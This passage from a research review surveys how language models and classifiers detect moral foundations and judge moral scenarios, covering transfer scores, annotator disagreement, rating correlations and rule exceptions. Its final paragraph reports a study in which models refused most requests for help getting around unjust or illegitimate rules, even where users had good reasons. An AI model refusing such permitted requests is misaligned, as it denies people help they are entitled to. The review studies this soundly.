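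Trager and colleagues trained BERT on each of the two corpora and tested it on both, after reducing the Twitter data to a comparable number of examples. The F1 scores were:

| Foundation | Tested on Twitter, trained on Twitter | Tested on Twitter, trained on Reddit | Tested on Reddit, trained on Reddit | Tested on Reddit, trained on Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
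| Loyalty | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Authority | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Purity | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

They call the transfer encouraging, and the scores are well above zero, but every score is lower than with training on the same platform, some by about half. For fairness, the F1 on Twitter fell from 0.82 to 0.35. The program trained on Reddit found only 23% of the fairness tweets, perhaps partly because equality and proportionality don't cover everything the Twitter annotators called fairness.

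To find which words cause these differences, Liscio and colleagues trained one BERT classifier for each of the seven Twitter topics and measured how much each word contributed to each prediction. They used SHAP, which removes words from a tweet in every combination and records how the predicted probability changes. A word's weight for a category is the sum of its contributions over all the tweets on a topic, and these weights are in effect a word list that the classifier learned.

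Some words have a high weight across topics. "Equality" counts strongly toward fairness in both All Lives Matter and Black Lives Matter tweets. The weights of other words depend on the topic. "Treason" has a weight for betrayal of 24.6 standard deviations from the average word in Black Lives Matter tweets but only 2.6 in All Lives Matter tweets, and "embarrassing" points strongly to degradation in tweets about the Baltimore protests but not in those about Hurricane Sandy. For subversion, the top words include "overthrow" and "mayhem" in All Lives Matter tweets and "encourage" and "defiance" in Black Lives Matter tweets, so the same label can stand for something that one group of writers fears and another recommends.

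Liscio and colleagues combined these differences into a single distance for each pair of topics. The greater the distance, the worse a classifier for one topic did on the other, with a correlation of −0.79. That correlation depends largely on two topics, the Baltimore protests and the hateful tweets, which have very few moral labels (only four of the hateful tweets are labelled fairness) and combine the largest distances with the lowest scores. Without them, the published figures give a correlation of only about −0.3, so distance may not reliably predict how well a detector will transfer. The classifiers had also trained on the other six topics before specializing in their own, so the transfer scores are probably higher than they would be on a new topic.

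A test with 159 crowd workers also gave mixed results. The workers compared the most influential words for different topics and said which topics seemed more alike. Their answers correlated with the computed distances at 0.74 for fairness, 0.20 for authority and −0.05 for purity.

### Fine-tuned or prompted?

A prompted language model needs no labelled training data, so it is not tuned to one domain. Researchers disagree about whether it detects moral content better than a fine-tuned classifier, and differences between their studies explain much of the disagreement.

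Fine-tuned classifiers usually perform best on text like their training data. On the mixed posts, the transfer version of MoralBERT scored 0.48 and GPT-4 scored 0.31. Part of this advantage comes from learning how the labels were made. For example, the Reddit corpus doesn't separate virtues from vices, so Preniqi and colleagues used a sentiment tool to choose between care and harm. A classifier can learn to imitate the tool, but GPT-4 had no information about it. On the Facebook posts, MoralBERT and GPT-4 scored almost the same.

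In a later revision of their paper, Trager and colleagues also prompted two language models with about 8 billion weights each. The better one scored an F1 of 0.41 on care, or 0.44 with five examples in the prompt. Fine-tuned BERT, a much smaller model, scored 0.62. On loyalty, the language model scored 0.21 and BERT scored 0.45.

Larger models do better. *Large Language Models meet moral values* (Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models on Reddit comments about everyday life and US politics. GPT-4 did best, with an average F1 of 0.55 across the five moral foundations when one prompt asked whether the comment was moral at all and a second asked about the foundations. When a single prompt asked for everything, its average F1 was 0.50. On the simpler question of whether a comment had any moral content, its F1 was 0.81.

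Bulla and colleagues did not compare these models with a classifier fine-tuned on moral labels, but Trager and colleagues reported BERT scores on the same corpus. GPT-4 scores higher than BERT on care (0.69 to 0.62) and lower on loyalty (0.42 to 0.45), authority (0.30 to 0.40) and purity (0.37 to 0.51). The comparison probably favours GPT-4, because Bulla and colleagues left out the comments on French politics, where annotators agreed least, and any comments that had only one annotator or whose annotators were unsure. The remaining 5,594 comments were presumably the clearer ones.

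*Less Is Moral* (Fu and Rizoiu, 2026) makes the widest comparison and introduces a detector called CHARM, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. CHARM used only 30% of the usual training texts from Twitter, Reddit and the news, but added three kinds of information: scores from Malik and colleagues' dictionary of cooperation words, a prediction of whether the text is hate speech, and labels showing which words in a text justify its moral category. These labels come from a multilingual dataset described in *MFTCXplain* (2025), which had only one annotator each for English, Persian and Italian, so agreement between annotators can't be checked in those languages. The dictionary mattered most on new kinds of text. Without it, CHARM's F1 on debate arguments dropped from 0.54 to 0.43.

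Fu and Rizoiu compared CHARM with Mformer, a plain prompt to a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, and MoVa, a 2025 framework that prompts a model about all the foundations together. The table gives their AUC results first and F1 second. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the label scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

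| Texts | Mformer | CHARM | MoVa | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter corpus | 0.89 / 0.77 | 0.87 / 0.72 | 0.77 / 0.57 | 0.64 / 0.47 |
| Reddit corpus | 0.84 / 0.66 | 0.91 / 0.72 | 0.80 / 0.48 | 0.63 / 0.40 |
| News | 0.72 / 0.53 | 0.83 / 0.55 | 0.68 / 0.37 | 0.55 / 0.26 |
| Debate arguments | 0.86 / 0.51 | 0.87 / 0.54 | 0.87 / 0.49 | 0.72 / 0.52 |
| Rules for social behaviour | 0.70 / 0.43 | 0.77 / 0.46 | 0.76 / 0.52 | 0.66 / 0.42 |
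| Rules about chatbot replies | 0.70 / 0.44 | 0.73 / 0.50 | 0.75 / 0.51 | 0.63 / 0.40 |
| Vignettes | 0.81 / 0.52 | 0.89 / 0.67 | 0.96 / 0.69 | 0.88 / 0.79 |

Mformer and CHARM were trained on the kinds of text in the first three rows, where they clearly outperform the prompts. In each of the last four rows, MoVa has a higher AUC than Mformer, though only barely on debate arguments, and performs about as well as CHARM. There is therefore good reason to use a fine-tuned classifier to label tweets about American politics, but a well-designed prompt is at least as promising for text unlike the classifier's training data.

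The choice of measure also changes the ranking. On the rules for social behaviour, CHARM is slightly ahead of MoVa in AUC but behind in F1. On the vignettes, MoVa has the best AUC by a wide margin, but the plain Qwen prompt has the best F1. This can happen because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while F1 also depends on the threshold above which the program answers "yes". A program can rank the texts almost perfectly and still get a mediocre F1 because its threshold is too low or too high. (Fu and Rizoiu also took the AUC figures for Mformer and MoVa from the MoVa paper but computed the F1 figures themselves, so some of the difference may come from the way they ran the programs.)

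### When the annotators may be wrong

Skorski and Landowska reached quite different conclusions in two papers from the same year. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* found that prompted models missed much of the moral content that annotators had marked. *Beyond Human Judgment* reports that prompted models miss far less than the annotators do. The papers differ mainly in how they treat disagreement among annotators.

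The first paper counted a foundation as present if any annotator had marked it. For the second, Skorski and Landowska used a statistical model that estimates the unknown true label of each text together with every annotator's error rates, giving more weight to annotators whose answers fit those estimates. They then added three language models as extra annotators: Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, all since replaced by newer versions. On average, the language models missed 19.4% of the moral content, compared with 52.7% for the human annotators. They wrongly flagged 16.1% of the texts without moral content, compared with 10.1% for the humans.

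With these error rates, the merging rule greatly affects which posts are labeled as moral. As a rough illustration, suppose 10% of posts are truly about care, and three annotators each catch half of those and wrongly flag 8% of the rest, independently of one another. A majority vote then labels about 7% of posts as care. The "at least one" rule labels about 29%, and fewer than a third of those are truly about care. If a language model that made no mistakes were scored against the "at least one" labels, it would seem to miss more than two thirds of the care posts.

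The rule also affects F1 by changing the share of posts that carry a label. A program that flags everything has an F1 of 0.13 if 7% of posts carry the label and 0.45 if 29% do. Because their labels were made in different ways, scores such as Mformer's 0.77 and MoralBERT's 0.48 are not comparable.

Whether language models outperform human annotators depends on the measure. Skorski and Landowska rank them by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of moral texts correctly flagged and the share of other texts correctly left unflagged. For detecting care in tweets, Claude scored 78% and the average annotator 71%. But Claude wrongly flagged 35.8% of the tweets that were not about care, while the annotators wrongly flagged only 6.9%. If 10% of tweets were about care, about 22% of Claude's flags would be correct, compared with 44% of a typical annotator's. Claude's F1 score would be 0.36 and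 the annotator's 0.47, so the annotator would rank higher on that measure.

It is also uncertain whether the annotators missed so much. Skorski and Landowska asked an independent expert to check a selection of posts in which the models had found much more moral content than the annotators, and the expert mostly sided with the models. This is some evidence that the annotators missed a lot, but it comes from one person. Some of the models' answers are also generous. Claude assigned all five foundations to a comment about a therapist who failed to keep a secret. It included sanctity on the ground that confidentiality is sacred. An annotator who marked only loyalty may have missed four foundations or just read the comment more narrowly, but the statistical model has to assume one right answer.

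*The Moralization Corpus* (2025) points to a similar difference in a related task, detecting text that moralizes. On a test set of 150 texts, model configurations agreed with one another more often that a text moralized than that it didn't, while human annotators showed the opposite pattern. The analysis also suggests that the models relied heavily on surface cues, while the humans caught more implicit cases. This is hard to reconcile with Skorski and Landowska's view that language models are more sensitive to subtle moral cues. However, the two studies address different questions, and neither resolves the disagreement for posts in general.

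### What errors do to a measured trend

Most researchers use a detector to compare rates, such as the share of moral posts before and after an election. Errors can distort such a comparison even when the detector is rather good. Let $s$ be its sensitivity, the share of moral posts that it flags (another name for recall), and $c$ its specificity, the share of other posts that it correctly leaves unflagged. If $p$ is the true share of moral posts, the measured share is

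$$m = sp + (1-c)(1-p)$$

Take a detector with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95, and suppose the true share falls from 10% to 5%:

$$0.70 \times 0.10 + 0.05 \times 0.90 = 0.115$$

$$0.70 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.0825$$

The true rate has halved, but the measured rate falls only 28%, from 11.5% to 8.25%, because the number of false alarms hardly changes when moral posts become rarer. At the lower rate, only 42% of flagged posts (3.5 out of every 8.25) are truly moral.

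If the researcher knows $s$ and $c$, the formula can be solved for the true share:

$$p = \frac{m + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

For the second period, this gives $(0.0825 - 0.05) / 0.65 = 0.05$, the true value. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests.

It is hard to estimate $s$ and $c$ precisely enough. If a researcher estimates the specificity from 200 hand-labelled non-moral posts and gets 0.95, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.92 to 0.98. With these values, the formula gives a true share between 0.4% and 9.2%, even if the sensitivity is known exactly. With 2,000 such posts, the range narrows to about 3.5% to 6.4%. When moral posts are rare, researchers should therefore spend most of their checking effort on non-moral posts.

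Sensitivity and specificity measured on the Twitter corpus may not hold for Facebook posts about vaccines, and they can change between the two periods of a study if the topics change. The safest course is to hand-label a random sample from each platform and period under study. Fu and Rizoiu did this kind of check when they applied CHARM to tweets about COVID-19. Three annotators labelled 100 tweets without seeing CHARM's predictions, and the AUC was 0.84. They warn that the results for rare categories need caution. A category that occurs in 3% of posts would appear only about three times in a random sample of 100.

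A random sample also allows a simpler correction that doesn't need separate estimates of $s$ and $c$. Suppose the detector flags 8.25% of all posts from a period. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, it flags 83 and the annotators mark 50 as moral. The detector's rate is 3.3 percentage points too high in the sample, so the researcher subtracts 3.3 points from 8.25% and gets 4.95%. Both corrections estimate the rate that human labels would give, so the result still depends on whether one annotator or a majority decides what counts as moral.

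Neither method identifies which flagged posts are false alarms. A researcher who needs a set with fewer false alarms can raise the threshold. If this raises specificity to 0.99 and lowers sensitivity to 0.50, and 5% of all posts are moral, then about 72% of the flagged posts are moral, but the detector misses half of the moral posts.

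## Can a model tell what kind of wrong a short scenario describes?

The moral concern in a vignette should be easier to name than the one in a tweet. A vignette usually describes one act that breaks one norm, and its developers have normally checked that participants see it that way, whereas tweets are often vague about what happened. The 2020 study by Xie, Hirst and Xu was an early test of this, with very few training examples. Later researchers instead asked language models how wrong the act in a vignette was.

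### Three sets and five representations

Xie, Hirst and Xu took their vignettes from three earlier psychological studies and named each set after the study's first author:

- The Chadwick set has 500 behaviours, each a good or bad example of honesty, loyalty, friendliness, charitableness or cooperativeness, which makes ten classes.
- The McCurrie set has 69 written descriptions of YouTube clips in which someone violates a moral foundation.
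- The Clifford set has 132 short descriptions of violations, which its developers wrote to overlap as little as possible between foundations.

They turned each vignette into numbers in five ways. One was a contextual embedding of the whole sentence. Another was the average of its word embeddings. A third used the embedding of the main verb alone, on the idea, which they trace to Kant, that some acts are wrong in themselves whoever does them to whom. The fourth, which they call moral sentiment, measured how far the words lie from the centroid of each foundation's dictionary words. The last averaged people's ratings of the words for pleasantness, intensity and sense of control, because Hume thought that moral judgment rests on emotion. (Neither philosopher would have recognized his theory in these numbers, so the results don't tell us much about who was right.)

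Each representation went through four standard classifiers. The results for logistic regression, usually the best of the four, were:

| Representation | Chadwick | McCurrie | Clifford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual embedding | 51.8% | 49.2% | 65.8% |
| Main verb only | 34.3% | 47.6% | 58.6% |
| Average of word embeddings | 13.2% | 38.0% | 32.3% |
| Moral sentiment | 8.4% | 38.0% | 32.3% |
| Emotion ratings | 8.0% | 38.0% | 23.3% |

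The contextual embedding comes first on all three sets, and it also has the highest average over the four classifiers on each.

### What counts as chance?

Xie, Hirst and Xu compare all these figures with a chance level of 10%. That is right for the ten Chadwick classes, but the other two sets have only five classes each, so random guessing would get 20%. On the Clifford set, the emotion ratings averaged 21.0% over the four classifiers, which is no better than guessing, even though it is about twice the 10% used for comparison.

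Even 20% is too low a baseline if one class is larger than the others. In the McCurrie column, three very different representations have the same accuracy, 37.95% before rounding. Probably none of them helped logistic regression separate the classes, so it always predicted the largest one. The study doesn't give the class sizes needed to confirm this, but a class of 23 vignettes among 61 can produce exactly this figure. If this explanation is right, the contextual embedding beats the real baseline by about 11 percentage points on this set, not 39. With the nearest-neighbour classifier, it scored 38.2%, barely above that baseline.

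The tests on the two smaller sets probably left out some vignettes. The published percentages only work out as whole numbers of correct answers if the tests covered 61 to 64 of the 69 McCurrie vignettes and 96 to 99 Clifford vignettes. Xie, Hirst and Xu excluded the liberty foundation, which probably explains the difference. Each round of testing on the Clifford set would then have covered 19 or 20 vignettes rather than 26.

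With so few vignettes, small differences mean little. On the McCurrie set, the contextual embedding beats the main verb by 1.7 points, which is a single vignette. On the Clifford set, the gap is about seven vignettes, and some of that could be luck. Much of the signal in these vignettes therefore seems to lie in the main verb, possibly because of how psychologists write them. Someone who wants a clear case of one violation and no other will tend to choose a verb that makes the violation obvious, while people who describe their own quarrels have no reason to.

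The Chadwick set is the strongest evidence for contextual embeddings, because it is the largest set and the main verb alone does much worse than they do. The moral sentiment representation also did worst on this set, averaging 9.5% over the four classifiers. A program that could tell good acts from bad ones and then guessed the trait would get about 20%, so the representation apparently didn't capture even that distinction. One reason may be that its foundations don't match the traits, since none corresponds to friendliness or honesty. Another may be that averaging over all the words dilutes the few that matter. The plain average of word embeddings, which includes the verb, also does far worse than the verb alone.

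### The errors

Xie, Hirst and Xu list nine errors of their best model, and some are plain mistakes. It labelled "Not offering service to someone who isn't dressed up to par" charitable, as though the "not" weren't there. It labelled "Holding back snide comments you have for a team member" unfriendly, although the person keeps quiet. It put a film star who agrees with a foreign dictator's attack on the United States under authority instead of the official answer, loyalty, perhaps because of the word "dictator".

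In other cases, the official answer is open to dispute. One vignette reads "A guy cheats his family out of their money and property." The model answered fairness, but the official answer is loyalty. Both seem correct, because Moral Foundations Theory names cheating as the opposite of fairness, and the victims are the man's own family. The model answered care for a basketball player who yells at his coaches. The official answer is again loyalty, but many people would probably choose authority, so both answers may be wrong.

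A single label per vignette can't represent such cases. If 55% of people see disloyalty in the family swindle and 45% see unfairness, a model that answers "fairness" is marked wrong even though almost half of them agree with it. Xie, Hirst and Xu also don't report how often one person, given the same five options, would choose the official category, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 34% on the Clifford set comes from model error.

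Four of the six listed errors on the foundation sets are missed violations of loyalty. These are only examples, but loyalty violations may well be harder to detect than care violations, because whether an act is disloyal depends on who the people are to each other. Working for a company, for example, becomes disloyal when the company is your family's main competitor.

Later models do much better on vignettes. In Fu and Rizoiu's comparison, the best prompting method ranked them by foundation almost perfectly. A rule of thumb such as "murder is wrong" leaves a model less to infer than a bare description of an act, because the rule already contains the judgment. *Pragmatic Inference for Improving Social Reasoning Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this easier version of the task. It has models name the foundation behind a rule of thumb by working out first the action, then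 its consequence and then the foundation.

Language models can also write new vignettes, which would help because the existing sets are small. For *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5-mini wrote new vignettes, and 39 people, mostly doctoral students, rated a mix of these and the originals for wrongness. The originals averaged 3.45 out of 5 and the new ones a similar 3.31. But two acts can be equally wrong for different reasons, so these ratings don't show that a vignette meant to illustrate disloyalty does so.

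### A direction for right and wrong

Other researchers left the kinds of wrong aside and looked for right and wrong in general. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, asked whether a language model's embeddings already contain a direction that runs from bad acts to good ones, before anyone trains the model on moral labels. They used BERT, and their method has four steps:

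1. Choose a set of verbs, some clearly good ("love", "help"), some clearly bad ("steal", "lie") and some neutral.
2. Put each verb into several questions, such as "Should I lie?", and average the sentence embeddings.
3. Find the direction along which these averages differ most. The standard technique for this is principal component analysis.
4. Score any new phrase by how far its embedding lies along that direction.

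If $u$ is the embedding of the phrase and $m$ a vector of length 1 in the chosen direction, the score is

$$\text{score} = u \cdot m$$

The researchers then divided all scores by the size of the most extreme one, for "killing people", so that this phrase gets −1.

For comparison, 29 students and 234 online participants answered 117 yes-or-no questions of this kind. The correlation between the score and the share of "yes" answers was 0.78 for the students and 0.79 for the online group. The score also reflects some context. "Killing time" gets 0.4, and "helping a thief" gets −0.2 while "helping" gets 0.5. Another test used 966 pairs of statements that differ by a few words, such as shooting at a paper target or at a person. The more acceptable statement scored higher in 84% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

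These are good results for a model that had seen no moral labels, but they depend partly on the researchers' choice of verbs. With randomly chosen verbs, the correlation with human answers was moderate at best and sometimes absent. This suggests that the direction appears when someone supplies verbs that already differ mainly in whether they are good or bad, and is not simply the most prominent feature of the embeddings. Even among those verbs, it accounts for only 25.6% of the variation, although the paper calls this the majority.

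The score is also much better at separating good from bad than at ranking acts within either group. "Helping old people" gets only 0.1, while the two groups of participants gave it 0.8 and 0.9. "Eating meat" gets −0.6, nearly as bad as "eating humans" at −0.7, but the students were evenly split on it and most of the online participants approved. Among the 11 published examples that the online group approved of, the correlation between the score and the group's answers works out to about zero. The correlation with the students' answers for the same 11 is about 0.5, mostly because of eating meat. Eleven examples are too few to be conclusive, but they show how a score with a correlation of 0.79 can still rank good acts poorly.

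### From right or wrong to how wrong

In *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023) tested whether a large language model could reproduce people's judgments of how wrong an act is, such as that murder is worse than lying. They collected 464 scenarios from five published studies, including the Clifford vignettes. After showing GPT-3.5 another 16 scenarios with their human ratings, they had it rate each of the 464 on a scale from −4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral). The model's ratings correlated with the average human ratings at 0.95. For one of the five sets, they could divide the participants by gender and age, and the correlation was above 0.93 for every group.

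Dillion and colleagues call this finding "just one anecdote," though many readers took it as evidence that models could stand in for people in psychological studies. They suggest that moral scenarios may be an easy case because the text usually includes what matters, such as an intentional act and a vulnerable victim. They report that people condemned coaches who root for the opposing team, another case of disloyalty that depends on a relationship, but GPT-3.5 did not. The model also judged the killing of enemies in war more harshly than people did.

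Dillion and colleagues checked whether the model had simply memorized the scenarios and their ratings during training, and concluded that it had not. Such checks can't easily rule out that the model had read a lot of very similar text.

Comparing a model's answers with an average also hides how much people differ. Dillion and colleagues say that a language model can act as only one participant, because it tends to reduce many opinions to the most typical one. An average of 0 might mean that everyone finds an act neutral, or that half of the participants admire it and half are appalled. A model that answers 0 matches the average in both cases, even though no participant in the second case holds that opinion.

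### Why correlation is not agreement

A correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. It ignores whether the ratings are the same. Take four invented ratings on the scale from −4 to 4:

| Act | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a friend's diary | −2 | −3 |
| Skipping a colleague's farewell party | −1 | −1 |
| Taking the stairs | 0 | 1 |
| Holding a door open | 1 | 3 |

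The correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y-\bar{y})^2}}$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the two ratings of an act and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ their averages over all the acts. The human average is −0.5, so the human ratings differ from it by −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The model's average is 0, so its differences are −3, −1, 1 and 3. That gives

$$r = \frac{4.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 4.5}{\sqrt{5 \times 20}} = \frac{10}{10} = 1$$

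The model's ratings correlate perfectly with the human ratings but match them on only one act. Every rating by the model is twice the human rating plus 1, and the correlation formula cancels out both the doubling and the added 1. A researcher could safely use this model to find out which of two acts people consider worse, but would get the wrong answer about whether people see any merit in taking the stairs.

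Matthew Grizzard and colleagues found much the same pattern in real ratings. (One of Grizzard's earlier studies had supplied some of the 464 scenarios.) According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), they compared the average ratings of 940 people on 60 situations with ratings from two models, the version of GPT-3.5 that Dillion and colleagues had used and the newer GPT-4o. The correlations were again high, but the model's rating clearly differed from the human average in 52 of the 60. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

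*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* reports a similar exaggeration in dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. The preferences in GPT-4 models' answers mostly ran in the same direction as people's but were stronger. For instance, the preference for saving the larger group had a strength above 0.9 for the models and 0.6 for people.

Grizzard and colleagues also found that one model gave the 60 situations only nine distinct scores and the other gave them only 16, while the human averages took 57 distinct values. Part of this difference comes from comparing a single rater with an average. One person using a nine-point scale can give at most nine distinct scores, while an average over hundreds of people can take almost any value and will rarely lie at either end of the scale. The models may therefore resemble an individual more than these figures suggest.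 But a researcher who wants to replace a sample of people needs the average, and the models give the same score to acts that the sample would rate differently. The researcher could use some human ratings to estimate how much the models exaggerate and correct for it, but no correction can separate two acts that got the same score.

### Changing a few words

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 of the same scenarios and reworded each to change its meaning while keeping most of the words. They randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded versions. They also gave both sets to four models: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights, and Centaur, which is that Llama model fine-tuned on about 10 million human answers from 160 psychological experiments.

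On the original wording, every model's ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.97 or higher, above the 0.95 that Dillion and colleagues reported. But these 30 scenarios are an easy test, because people rated all of them as clearly good or clearly bad, with no average between −1.9 and 2.4. Based on the published averages, a rater who gave all 16 good acts the same positive score and all 14 bad acts the same negative score would reach a correlation of 0.99. The models' high correlations therefore show that they can tell good from bad here, but almost nothing about whether they grasp differences of degree. GPT-4o-mini also exaggerated, rating 29 of the 30 scenarios more extremely than people did on average.

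On the reworded scenarios, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. Some of the changes, with the average ratings before and after, were:

| Original wording → new wording | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Set traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Took a shortcut to win a marathon → ran to win it | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
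| Tried to find a briefcase's owner → its key | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Campaigned to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |

People changed their ratings by 2.20 points on average and GPT-4o-mini by 0.42. The human average crossed zero in eight of the 30 pairs, but GPT-4o-mini's rating never did. GPT-4o-mini gave running a marathon to win almost the most unethical rating possible.

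The instructions, which were the same for models and people, stated that odd wording was not a mistake, so it is less likely that the model took "shave" for a typing error. Schröder and colleagues explain the results by how language models learn. They expect a model to respond sensibly to strings of words that resemble its training text, but not necessarily to a new meaning in familiar words.

That explanation is probably too strong. Llama and Centaur changed their ratings by 1.18 and 1.25 points, so they responded somewhat to meaning. After correction for multiple tests, their old and new ratings were not significantly more closely related than people's were, although a second analysis found that the rewording affected the models differently from people. The direction that Schramowski and colleagues found in BERT, a far smaller and older model, also picked the better of two similar statements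 most of the time. The rewordings were meant to mislead models, and some are strange enough that people disagreed widely about them. Many of the new human averages also lie near zero, and correlations tend to be lower when the ratings cover a narrower range. All four models are now old, and GPT-4o-mini was small even when it was new. The study is good evidence against trusting those models on unfamiliar scenarios, but a new test is needed to find out whether current models make the same mistakes.

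It also gives a reason to be careful with the original result. Researchers run a study because they don't know how people will respond, so new scenarios matter most to them. In *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, a reply to Dillion and colleagues, Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) argue that human subjects are indispensable. As Schröder and colleagues summarize one such argument, even if a model nearly always matched people, researchers could be sure it would match them in the next study only by asking people.

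## Why are everyday moral situations hard to judge automatically?

Everyday accounts of moral situations are messier than the vignettes in psychological studies. A small detail can change the verdict, rules have exceptions, decisive facts are missing, the wrongdoing may be implied rather than stated, and norms conflict. Researchers have studied these difficulties mostly separately, often by changing only one feature of a case.

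### Small details

Few law-abiding people would smuggle an illegal medicine for a stranger, but many might do it for their own child, even though the drug, the law and the illness are the same in both cases.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested contextual changes on 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a common moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They had GPT-4o write up to three variants of each dilemma while keeping the available actions the same. One variant spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do, one added a vivid description of suffering, and one replaced strangers with family. They gave every version to 22 language models 60 times, varying the question format and the order of the answers.

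Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. A shift of that size reverses a verdict only if the model was close to undecided, and 19 of the 22 leaned toward keeping the rule in the original versions. Still, the models clearly respond to context, as older models did. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) varied whether a harm was a necessary means to a good end or only a side effect. GPT-4, Claude-2 and people all rated harm less permissible when it was a means.

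In these experiments, the researchers chose the details to change. Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, instead started from human verdicts and looked for the details that might explain them. They collected verdicts of blame, support or neutral from 101 people on 300 short scenarios, 50 for each of six acts, including stealing and euthanasia. Each person judged 50 of them. Their program, COMETH, has four steps:

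1. A language model reduces each scenario to its core act, such as "to steal", and the program puts scenarios with the same act together.
2. Within each act, the program groups scenarios that received similar verdicts.
3. A language model lists features that scenarios in one group share and other groups lack, such as the victim's consent. The features must be descriptive, so "unfair" is not allowed.
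4. The program learns a weight for each feature and uses the weights to assign a new scenario to a group. It predicts the most common verdict in that group.

For the second step, the program measures how far the verdicts on a scenario, $P$, are from the average verdicts in a group, $Q$:

$$D(P \parallel Q) = \sum_v P(v) \ln \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

One scenario is "A farmer shoots a stranger walking toward his barn late at night." About 18% of participants blamed the farmer, 24% were neutral and 59% supported him. The nearest group averaged 8%, 33% and 59%, a distance of about 0.06. That is below the threshold of 0.12, so the program adds the scenario to the group. If no group had been close enough, it would have started a new one.

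Morlat and colleagues report that COMETH matched the majority verdict in about 60% of scenarios, compared with about 30% for language models asked directly. The gain was smaller for the largest model, with 80 billion weights, which scored 44 to 46% when asked directly and 57 to 63% as part of COMETH. This model did better with COMETH on scenarios about euthanasia, stealing and killing to protect someone, but worse on both kinds of lying and on illegal protest.

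The comparison also favours COMETH because it learned from the survey's verdicts, while the prompted models received no examples. Its features seem to have come from groups that included the test scenarios, which would raise its scores further. Some features are also wrong, such as "winter essentials" and "from warehouses", which the published example marks as present in "A father steals food to feed his starving children". Researchers can spot such errors because the method's weights are visible, but it has not yet been shown to find the details that people respond to.

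### Exceptions to rules

Most people accept that a cleaner may skip the line for a bathroom to clean it. The rule against cutting in line exists to share access fairly, and the cleaner isn't competing to use the bathroom. To judge such a case, a program has to account for the rule's purpose as well as what it forbids.

Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When to Make Exceptions*, collected 148 vignettes about three rules, with verdicts from US residents. One rule was invented for the study: a summer camp bans "cannonballing" into the pool, either because the splashes ruin children's art or because the noise distracts them. Some of the cases were:

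| Rule | Case | Said it was OK |
|---|---|---|
| No cutting in line | A traveller whose flight leaves in three hours | 5% |
| No cutting in line | A diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar | 88% |
| No interfering with others' property | Breaking all of a neighbour's windows for $100 | 3% |
| No interfering with others' property | Painting over a mural by the neighbour's daughter to stop a stranger from killing one's son | 87% |
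| No cannonballing, because of splashes | A small girl who makes little noise but a big splash | 32% |
| No cannonballing, because of noise | A child who is escaping from a bee | 70% |

The small girl's case shows why the ban's purpose matters. Her quiet jump would be a good excuse if the ban were meant to prevent noise, but it is meant to prevent splashes. The bee is a different kind of exception. Jumping in may still distract the other children, but the child has an urgent reason to do it.

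Jin and colleagues turned this reasoning into a series of prompts for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They ask the model what the rule is for, whether the act is compatible with that purpose, and who would gain or lose if someone broke the rule. Each answer becomes part of the next prompt. Finally, they ask whether, given all this, it is OK to break the rule.

When asked a single direct question, InstructGPT had an F1 of 0.54, averaged over "yes" and "no" in proportion to how common each was. The series of questions raised it to 0.64, compared with 0.58 for an extended version of Delphi. Accuracy rose only from 64% to 66%, and always answering "no" would get 61%. Nearly all the improvement came from the cases about lines, where F1 rose from 0.42 to 0.62, while F1 hardly changed on the cases about property.

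The method made the model less rigid. When asked directly, InstructGPT made almost all of its errors by applying the rule too rigidly. With the series of questions, that share fell to two thirds. But it did worst on the question about purpose, with an F1 of 0.37, below the 0.42 for random answers, so the improvement may owe more to the questions about gains and losses. When the researchers asked InstructGPT to explain its direct answers, it quoted the rule without mentioning the special circumstances in 79% of its explanations, and it ruled out cannonballing even on a day with no art class.

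Newer models can often discuss the reason for an exception, but they don't necessarily act on it. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested 18 model configurations, including versions of Claude 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on requests for help getting around a rule. In most of the 1,290 cases, the authority behind the rule was illegitimate, the rule was unjust or unfairly applied, or the user had a good reason for an exception. The models refused 75.4% of these requests, although they engaged with the reason against the rule in 57.5% of cases.

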